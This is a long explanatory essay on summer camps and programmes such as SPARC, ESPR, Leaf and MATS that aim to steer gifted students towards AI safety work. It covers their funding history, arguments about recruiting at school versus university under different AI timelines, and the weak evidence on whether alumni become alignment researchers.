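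Open Philanthropy thought that work on AI risk needed more people with experience in AI or machine learning. Its one stated concern about whom CFAR recruited was that CFAR might mostly attract people without that experience. It did not mention that a camp for brilliant students might speed up AI.

Open Philanthropy gave much less explanation for the later grants. In 2017 it expected ESPR to orient students towards problems that Open Philanthropy considered important. It categorised the grants from 2019 onwards as building the community of people who work to reduce global catastrophic risks. Parents who read only ESPR's self-description, which promises "a toolbox of useful concepts and techniques applicable in all walks of life", would not have guessed that this was why the camp was free.

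### Why it stopped

An exit grant is a last payment that gives an organisation time to find other supporters. SPARC received an exit grant of $180,000 and FABRIC one of $582,000, each enough for about a year. Open Philanthropy gave no reason for ending its funding of either organisation.

The most likely explanation begins with Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, which supplied most of the money that Open Philanthropy gave away. In mid-2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes", which it did not name and which made up less than 5% of its yearly grants. It said that it had expanded into too many areas and that its leaders lacked the time and energy to engage with them all. It took responsibility for the decision, which Open Philanthropy's staff had not made, and said that the choice did not reflect the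 value of the grantees' work.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit behind LessWrong, named some of the areas that he said Open Philanthropy could no longer support. They included efforts to build the rationality community, the moral status of digital minds, the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates, human genetic engineering, and anything politically right-leaning. He said the rule worked more like a blacklist than a change of priorities, because an organisation with ties to an excluded area could also lose funding for all its other work. His examples included SPARC and ESPR. He added that several Open Philanthropy staff had confirmed the general rule to him.

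Habryka was not a neutral observer, as Open Philanthropy had cut much of its funding for Lightcone and he thought its grants as a whole did more harm than good. But his account fits the timing of the exit grants, since SPARC's came within a few months of the announcement and FABRIC's soon after. It also fits the names of both organisations' camps, which include "rationality". Moskovitz replied publicly and accepted that the cuts had been made along broad lines, without judging each grantee. He disputed that he was only protecting his reputation, saying that every controversial grant also took up time, energy and political influence that he wanted to use for work he believed in more strongly. He did not discuss SPARC or ESPR.

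If Habryka is right, the camps lost their funding because of who they were associated with. The decision would then be poor evidence that the camps had failed, or that anyone at Open Philanthropy had come to fear their effect on AI capabilities. Neither Habryka nor Good Ventures suggested that anyone had this fear. The staff may still have had private doubts about the results, which would have made the camps easier to give up.

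The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, still invites proposals that "help new talent get into work" on the risks of very powerful AI, according to its *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*. A separate call, which CSDE, a research centre at the University of Washington, passed on in *Funding for Programs and Events on Global Catastrophic Risk* (2026), covers courses, workshops and retreats for people "at any career stage", which could in principle include a summer camp for schoolchildren. In October 2025 Good Ventures also became willing again to fund work on digital minds and some right-of-centre AI policy, but the public update did not mention the rationality community or its camps.

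### Who pays now

FABRIC gained a new backer, Carina Initiatives, an American philanthropic organisation that also became the main funder of Leaf and Non-Trivial. Carina wants to build "a better math talent system in the U.S." that finds hidden ability and sends more children to the frontiers of science and technology. Its description of this work does not mention AI safety. FABRIC is a slightly surprising choice for a funder focused on the U.S., since it is a Czech organisation that brings teenagers to England, but its ESPR programme does find mathematical talent and gives students from anywhere in the world a way to use it.

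SPARC turned to the finance industry for funding, and by 2026 it had $120,000 from "quant sponsors", firms that trade using mathematical models. Ten years earlier, it had expected only a few tens of thousands of dollars a year from companies of all kinds. Trading firms compete hard for people who are good at mathematics, so a programme with thirty gifted students is attractive to sponsor.

SPARC costs between $100,000 and $150,000 a year. For thirty students over eleven days, the upper figure comes to $5,000 per student, or about $450 a day. American prices rose by more than a third between 2015 and 2026, so after adjusting for inflation, SPARC costs roughly what it did before Open Philanthropy began funding it. FABRIC's costs per student seem to have been similar. Its exit grant of $582,000 for a year's operations comes to a little under $5,000 per student if each of its four camps in 2024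 took thirty students.

The trading firms' money would therefore cover all of SPARC's costs in a cheap year and four-fifths in an expensive one. The organisers would rather not have these firms as their only sponsors, and they asked donors on Manifund for extra money to support students' projects during and after the camp. They did not explain why, but a camp that wants its students to consider many ways of using their talents has good reason not to depend entirely on one industry that hopes to hire them.

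The programmes have so far kept teaching AI safety despite the change of sponsors, because the instructors choose what to teach. But they have lost the one large funder that gave money because students might go on to work on global catastrophic risks, and a trading firm has no obvious reason to ask how many of them do.

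## Is it better to reach people at school than at university?

A donor who wants a camp's alumni to work on AI safety has to decide whether sixteen is a good age to reach them. University students are a few years closer to a job, and far more programmes exist for them. Most of the debate about this took place within effective altruism (EA) and was about recruiting people to EA as a whole, but many people came to AI safety that way until about 2023.

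### What the multiplier argument takes for granted

Matt Wage gave an early version of the multiplier argument in *The haste consideration* (2012), on the website of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit. He imagined an altruist who does nothing useful for two years and then devotes the rest of her career to doing good. Alternatively, she could spend those two years recruiting one person who is at least as effective as she is, and then give up altruism. The second option does at least as much good, because the recruit does all the good she would have done. Wage thought most people could find such a recruit in less than two years if they went about it sensibly. He concluded that the next two years of an altruist's life might matter more than all the later ones.

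The conclusion follows because Wage stipulated that the recruit is just as capable and would otherwise have done nothing altruistic. In practice, the recruit must also stay interested and start work while it can still make a difference. All of this is harder to count on with a school pupil. Nobody knows how good a sixteen-year-old will be at research. She might have found the field at university anyway, in which case the camp only gave her a head start. She could also lose interest during the years of study still ahead of her. Wage called years spent studying and doing nothing altruistic "a major cost" of a career.

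Nine years later, Ryan Carey wrote in *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong* (2021) that nobody in EA seemed to believe Wage's argument any more. EA had grown by more than 50% a year around 2010 but by only about 10% a year from 2018 to 2020. Once a movement has reached most of the people open to its ideas, recruiting someone earlier mainly brings it to its full size sooner. Reducing Suffering's *The Haste Consideration, Revisited* likewise argues that starting two years earlier lets a movement exist a few years longer or gain somewhat more members, but does not double its eventual size.

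Carey had seen signs of the same slowdown in AI safety. If there was one, it did not last, since the field grew by roughly 40% a year between 2022 and 2025. His point about individual recruiters has held up better. His most successful recruits were close friends from high school and from a local LessWrong group, and his later recruiting achieved less than his own work. He suggested that some university students spend a total of about a month of full-time work on recruiting, and others about a year.

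Carey also complained that recruits tend not to change their minds when the recruiter does. A commenter replied with an example in which a year of recruiting produces two years of other people's work on some cause. The recruiter later discovers a cause ten times as valuable, and only a quarter of the recruits follow her. She has still gained six months of work on the better cause, worth five years on the old one. Carey accepted that his complaint was not an argument against recruiting early, though he still thought recruits change direction much less than he had once hoped. This matters more with younger recruits, because the field has longer to change before they join it. A camp that teaches students how to judge which problems are important is probably safer than one that teaches them a particular research programme.

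### Shlegeris's case for selective school outreach

In *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers* (Shlegeris, 2020), Buck Shlegeris, later the head of Redwood Research, argued that EA had given up on schools for bad reasons. People kept citing a few failed attempts to interest pupils in EA, such as Students for High-Impact Charity (SHIC). Shlegeris replied that these projects had been short and had done little selection of their audiences except by age. He predicted that a few hours of talks would have just as little effect on a few hundred ordinary undergraduates.

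University groups do well partly because they are at places like Oxford and Harvard, where they can choose from thousands of students the admissions office has already selected. A fair comparison would be with a school programme that also picks from a large pool, keeps its students for weeks or months, and lets them get to know each other. SPARC and ESPR were the only such programmes Shlegeris knew of.

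He saw several advantages in starting young:

- Fewer organisations compete for a teenager's attention, and many teenagers have time to explore ideas, especially between school and university.
- People seem to become harder to recruit as they age, at least from their thirties, so some may be open to an idea at seventeen and closed to it later.
- Someone who learns to reason well at sixteen has longer to practise, and can use the skill in choosing what to do next.

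He also suggested that teenagers might be easier to persuade because they have lower standards for who counts as knowledgeable. This may be true, but it is also one reason people worry about influencing minors.

Peter Hurford, who had thought a good deal about SHIC, saw influencing students' choice of degree as one of the best reasons to reach them before university. Another commenter often met people in EA who had studied something of little use to them and wished they had heard of EA sooner.

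Shlegeris was right that a failed school talk is poor evidence against a camp. But removing that evidence does not show that camps succeed. Ben Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, replied that many excellent people had come through university groups, so he could be confident that another good group would be useful. He had seen no comparable data from SPARC, and said that such data could change his mind. (In the 2023 survey of career influences, university groups got far more mentions than any camp.)

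### Four years in which to lose interest

Hurford's main worry was that a school pupil has about four years of university in which to drift away before doing anything useful. He also suspected that conscientious pupils try hard to please adults and may enthusiastically endorse views they do not hold strongly. An organiser who judges a camp by how the students talk on the last day could easily be too optimistic.

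Todd added that an undergraduate can soon take a step that is hard to reverse, such as accepting a job or moving to a city where many people work on the problem, whereas a pupil can only be encouraged to join a group at university. He therefore thought it made sense to improve the university groups first. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* warns that these groups can "easily fall apart" without strong organisers, so the value of a camp may depend on whether somebody competent is running a group at the student's university two years later.

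Neel Nanda, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, is a good example of how reaching people at school can go well. Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) includes his own account, alongside eight others that she summarises. Nanda discovered LessWrong at fourteen, through a Harry Potter fan novel, and went to ESPR at seventeen or eighteen, where he absorbed ideas about ambition and agency and met people from the community. He still expected to go into finance, and thought AI safety "kind of weird and vague".

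At Cambridge he made friends through the EA group. In his second year, a call with 80,000 Hours convinced him that he could try safety work without being sure he wanted to do it for life. After graduating in 2020 he nearly took a job at Jane Street, but instead did three research internships in a row before joining Anthropic. ESPR was clearly important to him, but so were the people he met over the next three years. Without them he might well have become a trader.

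### How much can a camp tell a sixteen-year-old?

Todd also doubted that EA had much useful advice for people this age. The usual recommendations are to go to a prestigious university, study something quantitative and do interesting projects, which good students already hear from their teachers and parents. Advice on which problem to work on is much less widely known. 80,000 Hours thought some options could be more than a hundred times better than others by a person's own values, but most people don't face that choice until later.

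A commenter suggested giving school pupils some less obvious advice, such as that they could consider economics or philosophy, and that one more doctor in a rich country makes less difference than they might expect. Todd agreed that this was worth saying, but thought that mathematics and physics often keep more options open, because graduates in either can go on to a doctorate in economics, while economics graduates would find it much harder to move to a doctorate in mathematics or physics.

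His objection is probably stronger for SPARC and ESPR. A student with an olympiad medal is likely to choose mathematics or computer science without anyone's help, and both are good subjects for a future alignment researcher. A camp can still give her a problem to think about while she learns the mathematics, and Todd granted that four more years to consider which cause to work on could be quite valuable.

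The objection that talent is harder to find in schools is easier to answer. Shlegeris conceded that gifted people are spread more thinly there than at top universities, and that their ability is harder to assess. Olympiads solve much of this problem for mathematics. They do not measure altruism or ambition, which one commenter thought were also easier to recognise in undergraduates. Another commenter said that famous private schools such as Eton select pupils who will probably have influence, but do not select for whether they will care about EA.

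### When did people in the field first hear about it?

When Shlegeris asked a small workshop of people new to EA's long-term causes whether they had heard of EA before they were eighteen, about two-thirds raised their hands. Most others he had asked wished they had heard of it earlier. The results of two larger surveys are more mixed.

Eli Rose and Claire Zabel ran the first of these for Open Philanthropy in late 2020. They invited 242 people, and 217 (about 90%) replied. They chose most of the invitees by asking advisers to name people who seemed likely to have especially valuable careers in fields such as AI safety, pandemic prevention and EA community-building. Open Philanthropy said it paid each respondent $200 for answering a questionnaire that probably took about three hours.

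The respondents first heard of EA or related ideas at a median age of 20 and a mean of just over 21. According to Open Philanthropy, 27% had heard of them by age 18, but only 9% by 16, the age of many camp students.

Rose also asked respondents what the best age to hear about these ideas would have been, and the average answer was about 16. This average is imprecise because people answered in their own words and Rose converted the answers into ages. "In high school" became 16 and "the earlier the better" became 12. Three people said age 0. Leaving out those who only said "the earlier the better" barely changes the average. Many respondents explained that they would have made different decisions about what to study, and some wished they had done their "soul-searching" before university. Open Philanthropy reported that only five wished they had heard later, and three of those had been eighteen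 or younger when they heard.

Rose took these answers as a real point in favour of school outreach, even after allowing for people misremembering their younger selves. Someone who is now convinced may imagine she would have been just as receptive at sixteen. A more serious problem is that nearly all the respondents were success stories. Anyone who heard about AI risk at fifteen, found the people strange and never came back would not have been invited, so the survey would have missed most of those for whom starting early was a mistake.

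Todd used results from the EA Survey, which is open to anyone in the movement, to challenge Shlegeris's show of hands. Among people who gave themselves the highest of five levels of engagement with EA, the median age at first hearing of it was 22. Fewer than 5% of all respondents had heard of it before they were 18. Most respondents in 2019 were aged 25 to 34, according to Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series*.

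This share is lower than in Open Philanthropy's survey, where 9% had heard of such ideas by the age of sixteen. The difference may come largely from the question, because Rose asked about a wider set of ideas, including those of the rationality community, which many teenagers meet through online fiction and blogs. It doesn't necessarily mean that early starters are more common among the most promising people.

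The 2019 data also showed that people who got involved at 20 were the most engaged on average. Those who joined at 18 were substantially more engaged than those who joined at 40, and so were those who joined between 15 and 17. Todd had first reported that people who joined at 18 were no more engaged than those who joined at 40, but Rose checked the data and found that this was a mistake. Todd called the correction an update in favour of reaching young people.

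David Moss, who had done the original analysis, filled in the rest:

| Age when they got involved | About as engaged as people who joined at |
|---|---|
| 18 or 19 | 21 |
| 17 | 22 or 23 |
| 15 or 16 | mid-twenties to thirties (few respondents, so very uncertain) |

Engagement declines only gently on either side of 20. People recruited at seventeen seem about as engaged as those recruited at twenty-two, so the data give no strong reason to prefer either age. Moss (2021), in *EA Survey 2020*, again found that engagement peaked at around 20, both among newcomers and among people who had joined years before. He warned against reading this as cause and effect, since less engaged people may have dropped out at different rates at different ages. Engagement is also only a rough guide to how much good someone does, and it does not show whether they work on AI safety.

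### The price of a four-year delay

A funder cannot use the survey answers about the ideal age to decide where to spend money, because the respondents were comparing earlier and later starts in their own lives. Someone who hears about AI risk at sixteen instead of twenty still graduates in the same year, so hearing earlier does not delay her work. But a funder has to choose between different people, and a fourteen-year-old funded this year will start work about four years later than an eighteen-year-old funded this year.

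Shlegeris put a number on the delay. If work loses 10% of its value for every year that one has to wait for it, a recruit who starts four years later is worth

0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66,

or 66% as much. Recruiting at school then breaks even if it costs about a third less per recruit. Shlegeris thought a saving of 35% was plausible, given the other advantages of youth, but he had no figures for what recruits of either age actually cost.

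The 10% rate makes no separate allowance for the possibility that the work will come too late to matter at all. Researchers may arrive to find that AI systems do alignment research better than they can, or that a catastrophe has already happened. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the chance of this is 20% in each year. Every year of delay then multiplies the value by 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and a four-year delay leaves

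0.72⁴ ≈ 0.27,

or 27%. To be worth choosing over a university recruit, a school recruit must now be about 3.7 times as cheap, or 3.7 times as valuable, or some combination of the two.

More generally, if the yearly discount is *d*, the yearly chance that the work comes too late is *h*, and the delay is *k* years, the later recruit is worth

[(1 − *d*)(1 − *h*)]*ᵏ*

as much as the earlier one. The table keeps the discount at 10% and varies the rest.

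| Yearly chance of being too late | Time until the odds reach 50% | Value after a four-year delay | Value after a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | never | 66% | 81% |
| 5% | 13.5 years | 53% | 73% |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 43% | 66% |
| 20% | 3.1 years | 27% | 52% |
| 30% | 1.9 years | 16% | 40% |

The last column fits the camps better. Shlegeris compared students entering high school with students entering university, but most of SPARC's students are sixteen or seventeen, only about two years younger than a new undergraduate. At a 20% yearly risk, reaching them needs to be 1.9 times as cost-effective as reaching new undergraduates, rather than the 3.7 times needed for students entering high school.

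SPARC and FABRIC have spent up to about $5,000 per student on their camps, and a weekly reading group in a university dining hall must cost much less. The camps' best hope of being better value than university groups is that a larger share of their students go into AI safety, or that those who do are unusually good. A single outstanding researcher could justify a large difference in cost, which is why the camps put so much effort into selection.

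### If AI arrives before the students do

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) differ by decades. *Where is AI in 2026 and Where is it Going*, a set of slides from the Hawaii Department of Labor (June 2026), gives 2027 for Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 2028 for Sam Altman of OpenAI, and early 2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts. It gives about 2032 for Ajeya Cotra, another well-known forecaster, but describes this date as a reconstruction from her remarks. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, expects AGI in five to twenty years, and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer, expects it in the 2030s or 2040s.

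These dates give some idea of which row of the table to use, although the people who gave them do not all mean the same thing by AGI, and its arrival would not necessarily make every human researcher useless immediately. Anyone who agrees with Altman would expect a sixteen-year-old at a 2026 camp to graduate too late, and would use a yearly risk of 30% or more. Someone who expects AGI around 2040 would use about 5%, in which case the delay makes school outreach only slightly less valuable.

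The forecasts also change. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* (2025), a guide for student organisers, reports that in 2023 Cotra expected AI to be able to do nearly all remote work by around 2036. In early 2025 Kokotajlo gave even odds to 2027 or sooner. By mid-2026 her estimate seemed to have moved earlier and his slightly later. The guide concludes from such forecasts that field-building is "on a deadline", and advises groups to concentrate on graduate students and skilled researchers who could make a real contribution within two or three years. By that standard, a school camp is a very poor investment.

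Commenters on Bergal's 2026 article had a similar argument. One expected AGI-like systems by 2028 and guessed that half of the people who took up AI safety in the following year would never catch up with AI systems in research ability, so he would already put less effort into the earliest stages of recruitment. Another replied that little of the field's good comes from research, and most comes from helping people understand the situation and respond to it. The first agreed that his argument was much weaker for policy and communications. That reply only slightly strengthens the case for the camps, because they select for mathematical ability and their alumni are better suited to research than to policy or communications.

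Bergal accepted that the timelines objection "bites somewhat" for work with high-school students. She did not think it mattered much for other work, because people, including some undergraduates, often begin useful work within a year of getting involved. Someone replied that this was sometimes true of high-school students too, but gave no names or numbers. A commenter on the 2025 guide thought that undergraduates often look more promising than graduate students over two years, because people with little experience have produced some of the best work in AI safety.

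If a few exceptional pupils can contribute within a year, the calculation is different for them. The exponent *k* in the formula is the delay before someone starts to contribute, so a seventeen-year-old who can do useful research next summer is discounted no more than an undergraduate who can do the same. Organisers worried about short timelines could look for such students, prefer older applicants, and help them start research immediately instead of after a degree. PAIR is better placed to do this than SPARC because it has older students and an interest in research.

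A slower path to AGI would restore much of the value of reaching people early. Progress might be slower because the technology proves harder than expected, or because governments and companies deliberately slow it down. A funder who is unsure should give the slower possibilities more weight than their probability alone suggests, because those are the ones in which students of either age have time to do much. Suppose she gives even odds to a 20% yearly risk and to no risk at all, and that an eighteen-year-old starts work in four years and a fourteen-year-old in eight. The older student has a 70% chance of being in time and the younger one 58%. With the 10% discount, the younger is worth about 54% as much as the older. Calculating the younger student's relative value separately under each assumption gives 27% and 66%, which average only 46%.

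## Do the programmes produce alignment researchers?

Some former participants now do alignment research. It is hard to say how many, and harder to say how many would have done so without a camp. There is little evidence, and the one direct comparison between accepted and rejected teenagers had discouraging results.

### Where participants go

SPARC's organisers told donors on Manifund that alumni had founded companies with high valuations and published notable research. They gave no numbers and did not say whether any of the research was on alignment. Shlegeris wrote in *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers* that he knew of "a decent number" of people from SPARC and ESPR who had gone to work directly on the problems that EA considers most important, which include pandemics as well as AI. He thought some of their work was very promising, but did not estimate what share of participants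 had gone into such work.

Trading firms presumably hire some alumni too, or they would have less reason to sponsor SPARC. The destinations also overlap. Neel Nanda, who attended ESPR, has worked on safety at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so he could be counted under AI companies or alignment research, depending on whether alumni are sorted by employer or by job.

SPARC is the only one of the residential camps with many alumni old enough for their careers to be assessed. Someone who attended the first camp at seventeen is now about thirty-one. The eight camps from 2012 to 2019 took roughly 240 students, nearly all of whom have had time to finish a first degree. Most of FABRIC's alumni are still at university, so even a perfect record of what they are doing now would provide little evidence about their careers.

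Non-Trivial and Leaf, the two mainly online programmes, publish more. According to *Help us find and support the world's most talented*, they have traced over 500 former participants, and more than forty alumni have been staff, organisers or fellows at an EA or AI safety organisation. That is about 8% if all forty are among those traced. But the organisations include university EA societies, several groups that work on biological risks, and Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to charity. The number doing alignment research must therefore be much smaller.

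More than half of the alumni who reported a university were at an Ivy League college or one of the world's top ten. This is weak evidence that the programmes helped them, because the students they admit tend to get into good universities anyway. On Non-Trivial's 2026 research course, for example, the median student's score on a puzzle test was just below the 99.9th percentile for adults. In its 2024 review, Non-Trivial acknowledged that two years was too short to judge its effect on the world's problems, and only 36% of the former students it surveyed had replied.

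### One researcher and many influences

Nanda, who nearly became a trader, reached Anthropic through LessWrong, ESPR, the Cambridge EA group, a call with 80,000 Hours and three internships. His career shows how hard it is to judge how much a camp contributed, even when the participant has described every step.

*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports that a careers adviser at 80,000 Hours put him in touch with people doing safety research, some of whom he already knew. Although the camp had given him ideas about agency, he had still lacked the "agency/inspiration" to contact them himself. He thought his first internship, in safety theory at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had achieved nothing useful, and the one at the Center for Human-Compatible AI was "a bit of a mess" because he did it remotely from eight time zones away. Yet the year as a whole convinced him that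 he could have a career in the field. He then worked at Anthropic under Chris Olah, a pioneer of mechanistic interpretability, and found that the subject suited him. He thinks he was bound to stay after that.

Each programme can have a well-defined counterfactual effect, but adding these effects across programmes can give the wrong total. Suppose Nanda would have become a trader if any one of ESPR, the Cambridge group and the careers call had been missing. Each organisation could then truthfully say that he would not be in the field without it, and a funder who added up their claims would count three researchers instead of one. If instead the group and the call would each have been enough without the other, removing either one would have changed nothing, so neither would get any credit by the same test.

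Adults often attend more than one AI safety programme. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 people from nine fellowships, found that over a tenth had gone on to another fellowship. It found thirteen links between MATS and SPAR, a programme that gives newcomers a research mentor, and nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp. When one of these people gets a job, both programmes can include it in their statistics, as can a summer camp the person attended at sixteen.

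Nanda might also have gone into alignment research without ESPR. A fourteen-year-old who finds LessWrong and is then keen to attend a rationality camp may well meet the same ideas and people again at university.

### What the 2023 survey can tell us

In the 2023 survey by Bergal's team, 82 of the 329 respondents named a university group among their main influences, while seven named ESPR and six named the Atlas Fellowship. The comparison changes when these counts are divided by the number of students each has taught.

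ESPR had probably taught about 200 students by then, if it took twenty in its first year and thirty in each of the next six. Its seven mentions would equal 3.5% of that number. Atlas taught 111 fellows in its first summer, so its six mentions come to about 5%. University groups had 82 mentions, which would match ESPR's rate only if the groups had had about 2,300 members in total, and they have almost certainly had many more. The camps may therefore have had more influence per participant than the groups, though they also cost far more per participant.

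This calculation is only a corrective to the raw counts, and it has its own problems. Some people who named a camp may have taught there. Aric Floyd was teaching at Atlas when he met the colleague who later brought him into his job presenting videos about AI for 80,000 Hours. The respondents also included promising people early in their careers, some of whom may have been students with no job in the field.

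The choice of respondents is a bigger problem. The funder found them ad hoc, partly through field-building organisations. Respondents also knew that the funder was asking, which may have made them more likely to think of programmes it had paid for, such as ESPR and Atlas. Bergal mentions both biases and says her team tries to correct for them when using the data. Like the 2020 survey, this one largely missed people who had lost interest, so it cannot show what fraction of a camp's participants go into AI safety.

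SPARC's absence from the published table proves very little, since it may have had four mentions, one short of the cutoff. A camp as influential as ESPR, with seven expected mentions in a sample like this, would still get four or fewer about one time in six by chance. Respondents may also have named a friend or teacher they met at SPARC instead of the camp. Open Philanthropy, the funder, was even more cautious with its 2020 survey. It published only the ten highest scorers on each measure because it feared that readers would think worse of the others than the evidence justified.

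### Better records from programmes for adults

MATS publishes far more about its alumni than the camps do. In early to mid-2024 it surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 (46%) replied. MATS reported that 49% of respondents had jobs or internships in alignment and related safety research, and another 29% did alignment research independently. One person (1.4%) worked on capabilities.

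Of the alumni who answered the survey, 78% were in alignment research, but 85 of the about 157 alumni did not answer. The share among all alumni could therefore be anywhere from 36%, if none of those 85 did alignment research, to 90%, if all of them did. MATS warned that engaged and successful people were more likely to have answered another survey in 2025, which had 123 responses, and that its results were best read as an upper limit on the programme's effect.

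By 2026 MATS said that about 80% of its alumni worked in AI safety or security. Its call for the previous cohort had given the same figure only for people who finished before 2025, possibly because recent fellows are often still looking for work. The programme's long-term career data reportedly show eight alumni in safety roles for each one in a capability role. If both figures are right, about 10% of alumni, or some 45 of its 446 fellows, are in capability roles.

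The 2024 survey had suggested a much smaller share. Its respondents may have been unusually committed to safety, and some alumni may have changed jobs since. The categories are also imprecise. Two more people from the same cohorts chose the capability label after MATS had compiled its statistics. Of the three who have now chosen it, one described their work as both alignment and pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) at Anthropic, and another was at an incubator, working on start-ups meant to improve AI safety.

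BlueDot followed up 342 people who had taken its AI safety course in 2022 and found that 123 of them, more than a third, were working on safety more or less full time. Eighteen of the 123 had already been doing so when they applied, and another 85 had wanted a career in the field and had tentative plans for getting one. Only 20 had shown no such interest, and BlueDot believed that most of these would not have entered the field without the course. The course therefore seems to have changed the direction of about 6% of the people followed up, though it may also have helped the 85 who already had plans to start sooner or do better work.

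Applying any of these rates to the summer camps would be a mistake. People apply to MATS to spend about three months on AI safety research, and 60% of those who answered its 2024 survey had a master's degree or a doctorate. A SPARC student applies for ten days of mathematics, estimation, markets and much else, with AI as an option. MATS can check where its fellows are working a year later, but a camp has to wait for its students to finish university, where many will discover other interests. A much smaller share of campers will probably become alignment researchers. The ratio of eight to one may not hold for them either, because MATS fellows have already chosen to try safety research, while a student may leave a camp with only a general interest in AI.

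### Would they have done it anyway?

If four of a camp's thirty students later become alignment researchers, and so do three of thirty equally able and curious students who stayed at home, the camp has added only one person to the field. It can name all four on its website, but three of them would have become researchers anyway, because the camp selected students who were already able and curious.

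Olympiad scores predict later research output. The economists Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaulé followed people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Each additional point, out of a possible 42, was associated with about 2.6% more mathematics papers and 4.5% more citations. A programme that selects high scorers is therefore likely to have distinguished alumni, even if it has no effect on them.

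Agarwal and Gaulé also found that contestants from poor countries went on to publish much less than contestants from rich countries with the same scores. This is more encouraging for the camps, because it means that exceptionally talented students do not always succeed without help. Maryam Mirzakhani, who later won the Fields Medal, did not excel at mathematics when she started middle school in Tehran and was more interested in literature. She developed into a mathematician while Iran was expanding its olympiad training camps and university workshops for gifted pupils. A Californian student whose father is a mathematician probably needs a free summer camp less than an equally gifted student in a country with few good teachers. SPARC and ESPR admit both kinds of student and may well do more for the second.

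Selection for interest matters as well as selection for ability. In MATS's 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. People willing to do months of unpaid research seem likely to enter the field even without MATS, although they may just have thought the programme was very good. Leaf seems to have less of this problem. Half of the students in its winter 2026 courses told Leaf that they had not come across 80,000 Hours, EA or a few similar sources in the previous three months, and only 6.4% had spent more than ten hours on such material. Any who end up in AI safety are therefore less likely to have been heading there already.

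The adult programmes have done little to separate their own effect from selection. In 2026 an evaluation specialist from outside the field reviewed what seventeen of them, including MATS and BlueDot, had published. None had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants or any other comparison group. Programmes that discussed their counterfactual effect relied on what participants thought would have happened without the programme. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims.

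She also pointed out that a job for an alumnus enlarges the field only if the alumnus would not have entered it otherwise and the job would not have gone to somebody equally good. The second condition is hard to meet when fellowships train more people each year than the field employs. It is probably easier to meet for an exceptional researcher, the kind the camps hope to find.

Ryan Kidd, the director of MATS, replied that the programme mainly aims to get strong people into safety careers as fast as possible, and that many of them might have arrived eventually. He also said that Coefficient Giving, the main funder, had made several detailed studies of MATS's impact but never published them, so other donors can't use them to decide whether to give. Others mentioned benefits that a count of new recruits would miss, such as helping employers identify good candidates or introducing people who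 later start an organisation together. These are reasonable points, and speed has value if time is short, but a donor who hears that a programme "produced" a researcher will usually take it to mean more than that the researcher started six months early.

### The disappointing result at Leaf

The closest thing to a proper test of a camp for teenagers is a study of the Changemakers Fellowship, a residential programme that Leaf ran in 2023 and that drew 755 applicants. Jamie Harris, who managed Leaf at the time, and the researcher Michael Noetel compared accepted students with those Leaf had narrowly rejected. They followed up with both groups after three months and adjusted statistically for differences between them.

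Leaf's *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots* describes the results as disappointing. Harris found some evidence of positive changes, but less than he had hoped for given the programme's cost. He estimated that it was only about a third as cost-effective as the previous year's residential programme, even though he had more experience and put more time into it. He also concluded that Leaf's own online courses or Non-Trivial's fellowship had already found some of the most promising participants and helped them about as much as the residential programme did. He decided to give up residential programmes indefinitely.

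This result should worry people who run camps, though it is far from decisive. Leaf did not publish the size of the effects or the margin of error, so outsiders cannot tell whether the study found a small benefit or was too small to detect a larger one. Three months is long enough to see whether a student has new plans, but not whether she becomes a researcher. SPARC and ESPR also select more heavily for mathematics and have different staff, so the result may not apply to them. On the other hand, enthusiasm for a summer programme usually fades. After its 2022 programme, Leaf saw some unexpected engagement in the first weeks and was disappointed by what followed. If a camp has little visible effect after three months, one needs a good reason to expect a large effect after six years.

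Harris turned to online courses. An early 2024 round cost roughly £250 for each student who completed a course at the highest level. Online students reported changing their university and career plans about as often as those at the residential programme, but this comparison is weaker than it sounds because it relies on the students' own reports. In the winter 2026 courses, 82.5% of students said that their views on the world's most pressing problems had shifted. But when Leaf asked students a question about priorities before and after a 2025 course, their answers showed very little net change. Both results can be true, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out in the average. A student's feeling that her views have changed is therefore poor evidence that a programme moved people towards AI safety.

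### Comparing applicants near the line

Leaf's basic method was good. A programme cannot observe what its students would have done without it, but it can compare them with similar applicants it narrowly rejected. Suppose a camp ranks its applicants and takes the top thirty. The thirtieth and thirty-first are probably about equally good, and which of them gets in depends largely on the taste of whoever reads the forms. If people just above the line later go into alignment research much more often than people just below it, the camp is the most likely reason. Statisticians call the full version a regression discontinuity design. They estimate how outcomes rise with the admission score on each side of the line and look for a jump at the line.

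The economists Atila Abdulkadiroğlu, Joshua Angrist and Parag Pathak compared pupils who narrowly got into the exam schools of Boston and New York with pupils who narrowly missed. Those who got in had much higher-achieving classmates, but their test scores and the colleges they went to were hardly any better. Most of the schools' strong record therefore came from selecting strong pupils.

Narrowly winning a competition can matter in other settings. Among young Dutch scientists competing for an early-career grant, those just above the funding cutoff received more than twice as much research funding over the next eight years as those just below it. The winners were no better to begin with, but they could list the grant on later applications and were more willing to apply again. A camp offers gifted classmates, as an exam school does, and a credential and some confidence, as a grant does, so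 it might work like either one. It also tries to change what students work on, which neither an exam school nor a grant is meant to do.

A lottery would be better still. The camp could admit its clear favourites, then draw lots among the next group, whom the organisers cannot confidently rank. The winners and losers of the draw would differ only by chance, so comparing them would require no statistical adjustment.

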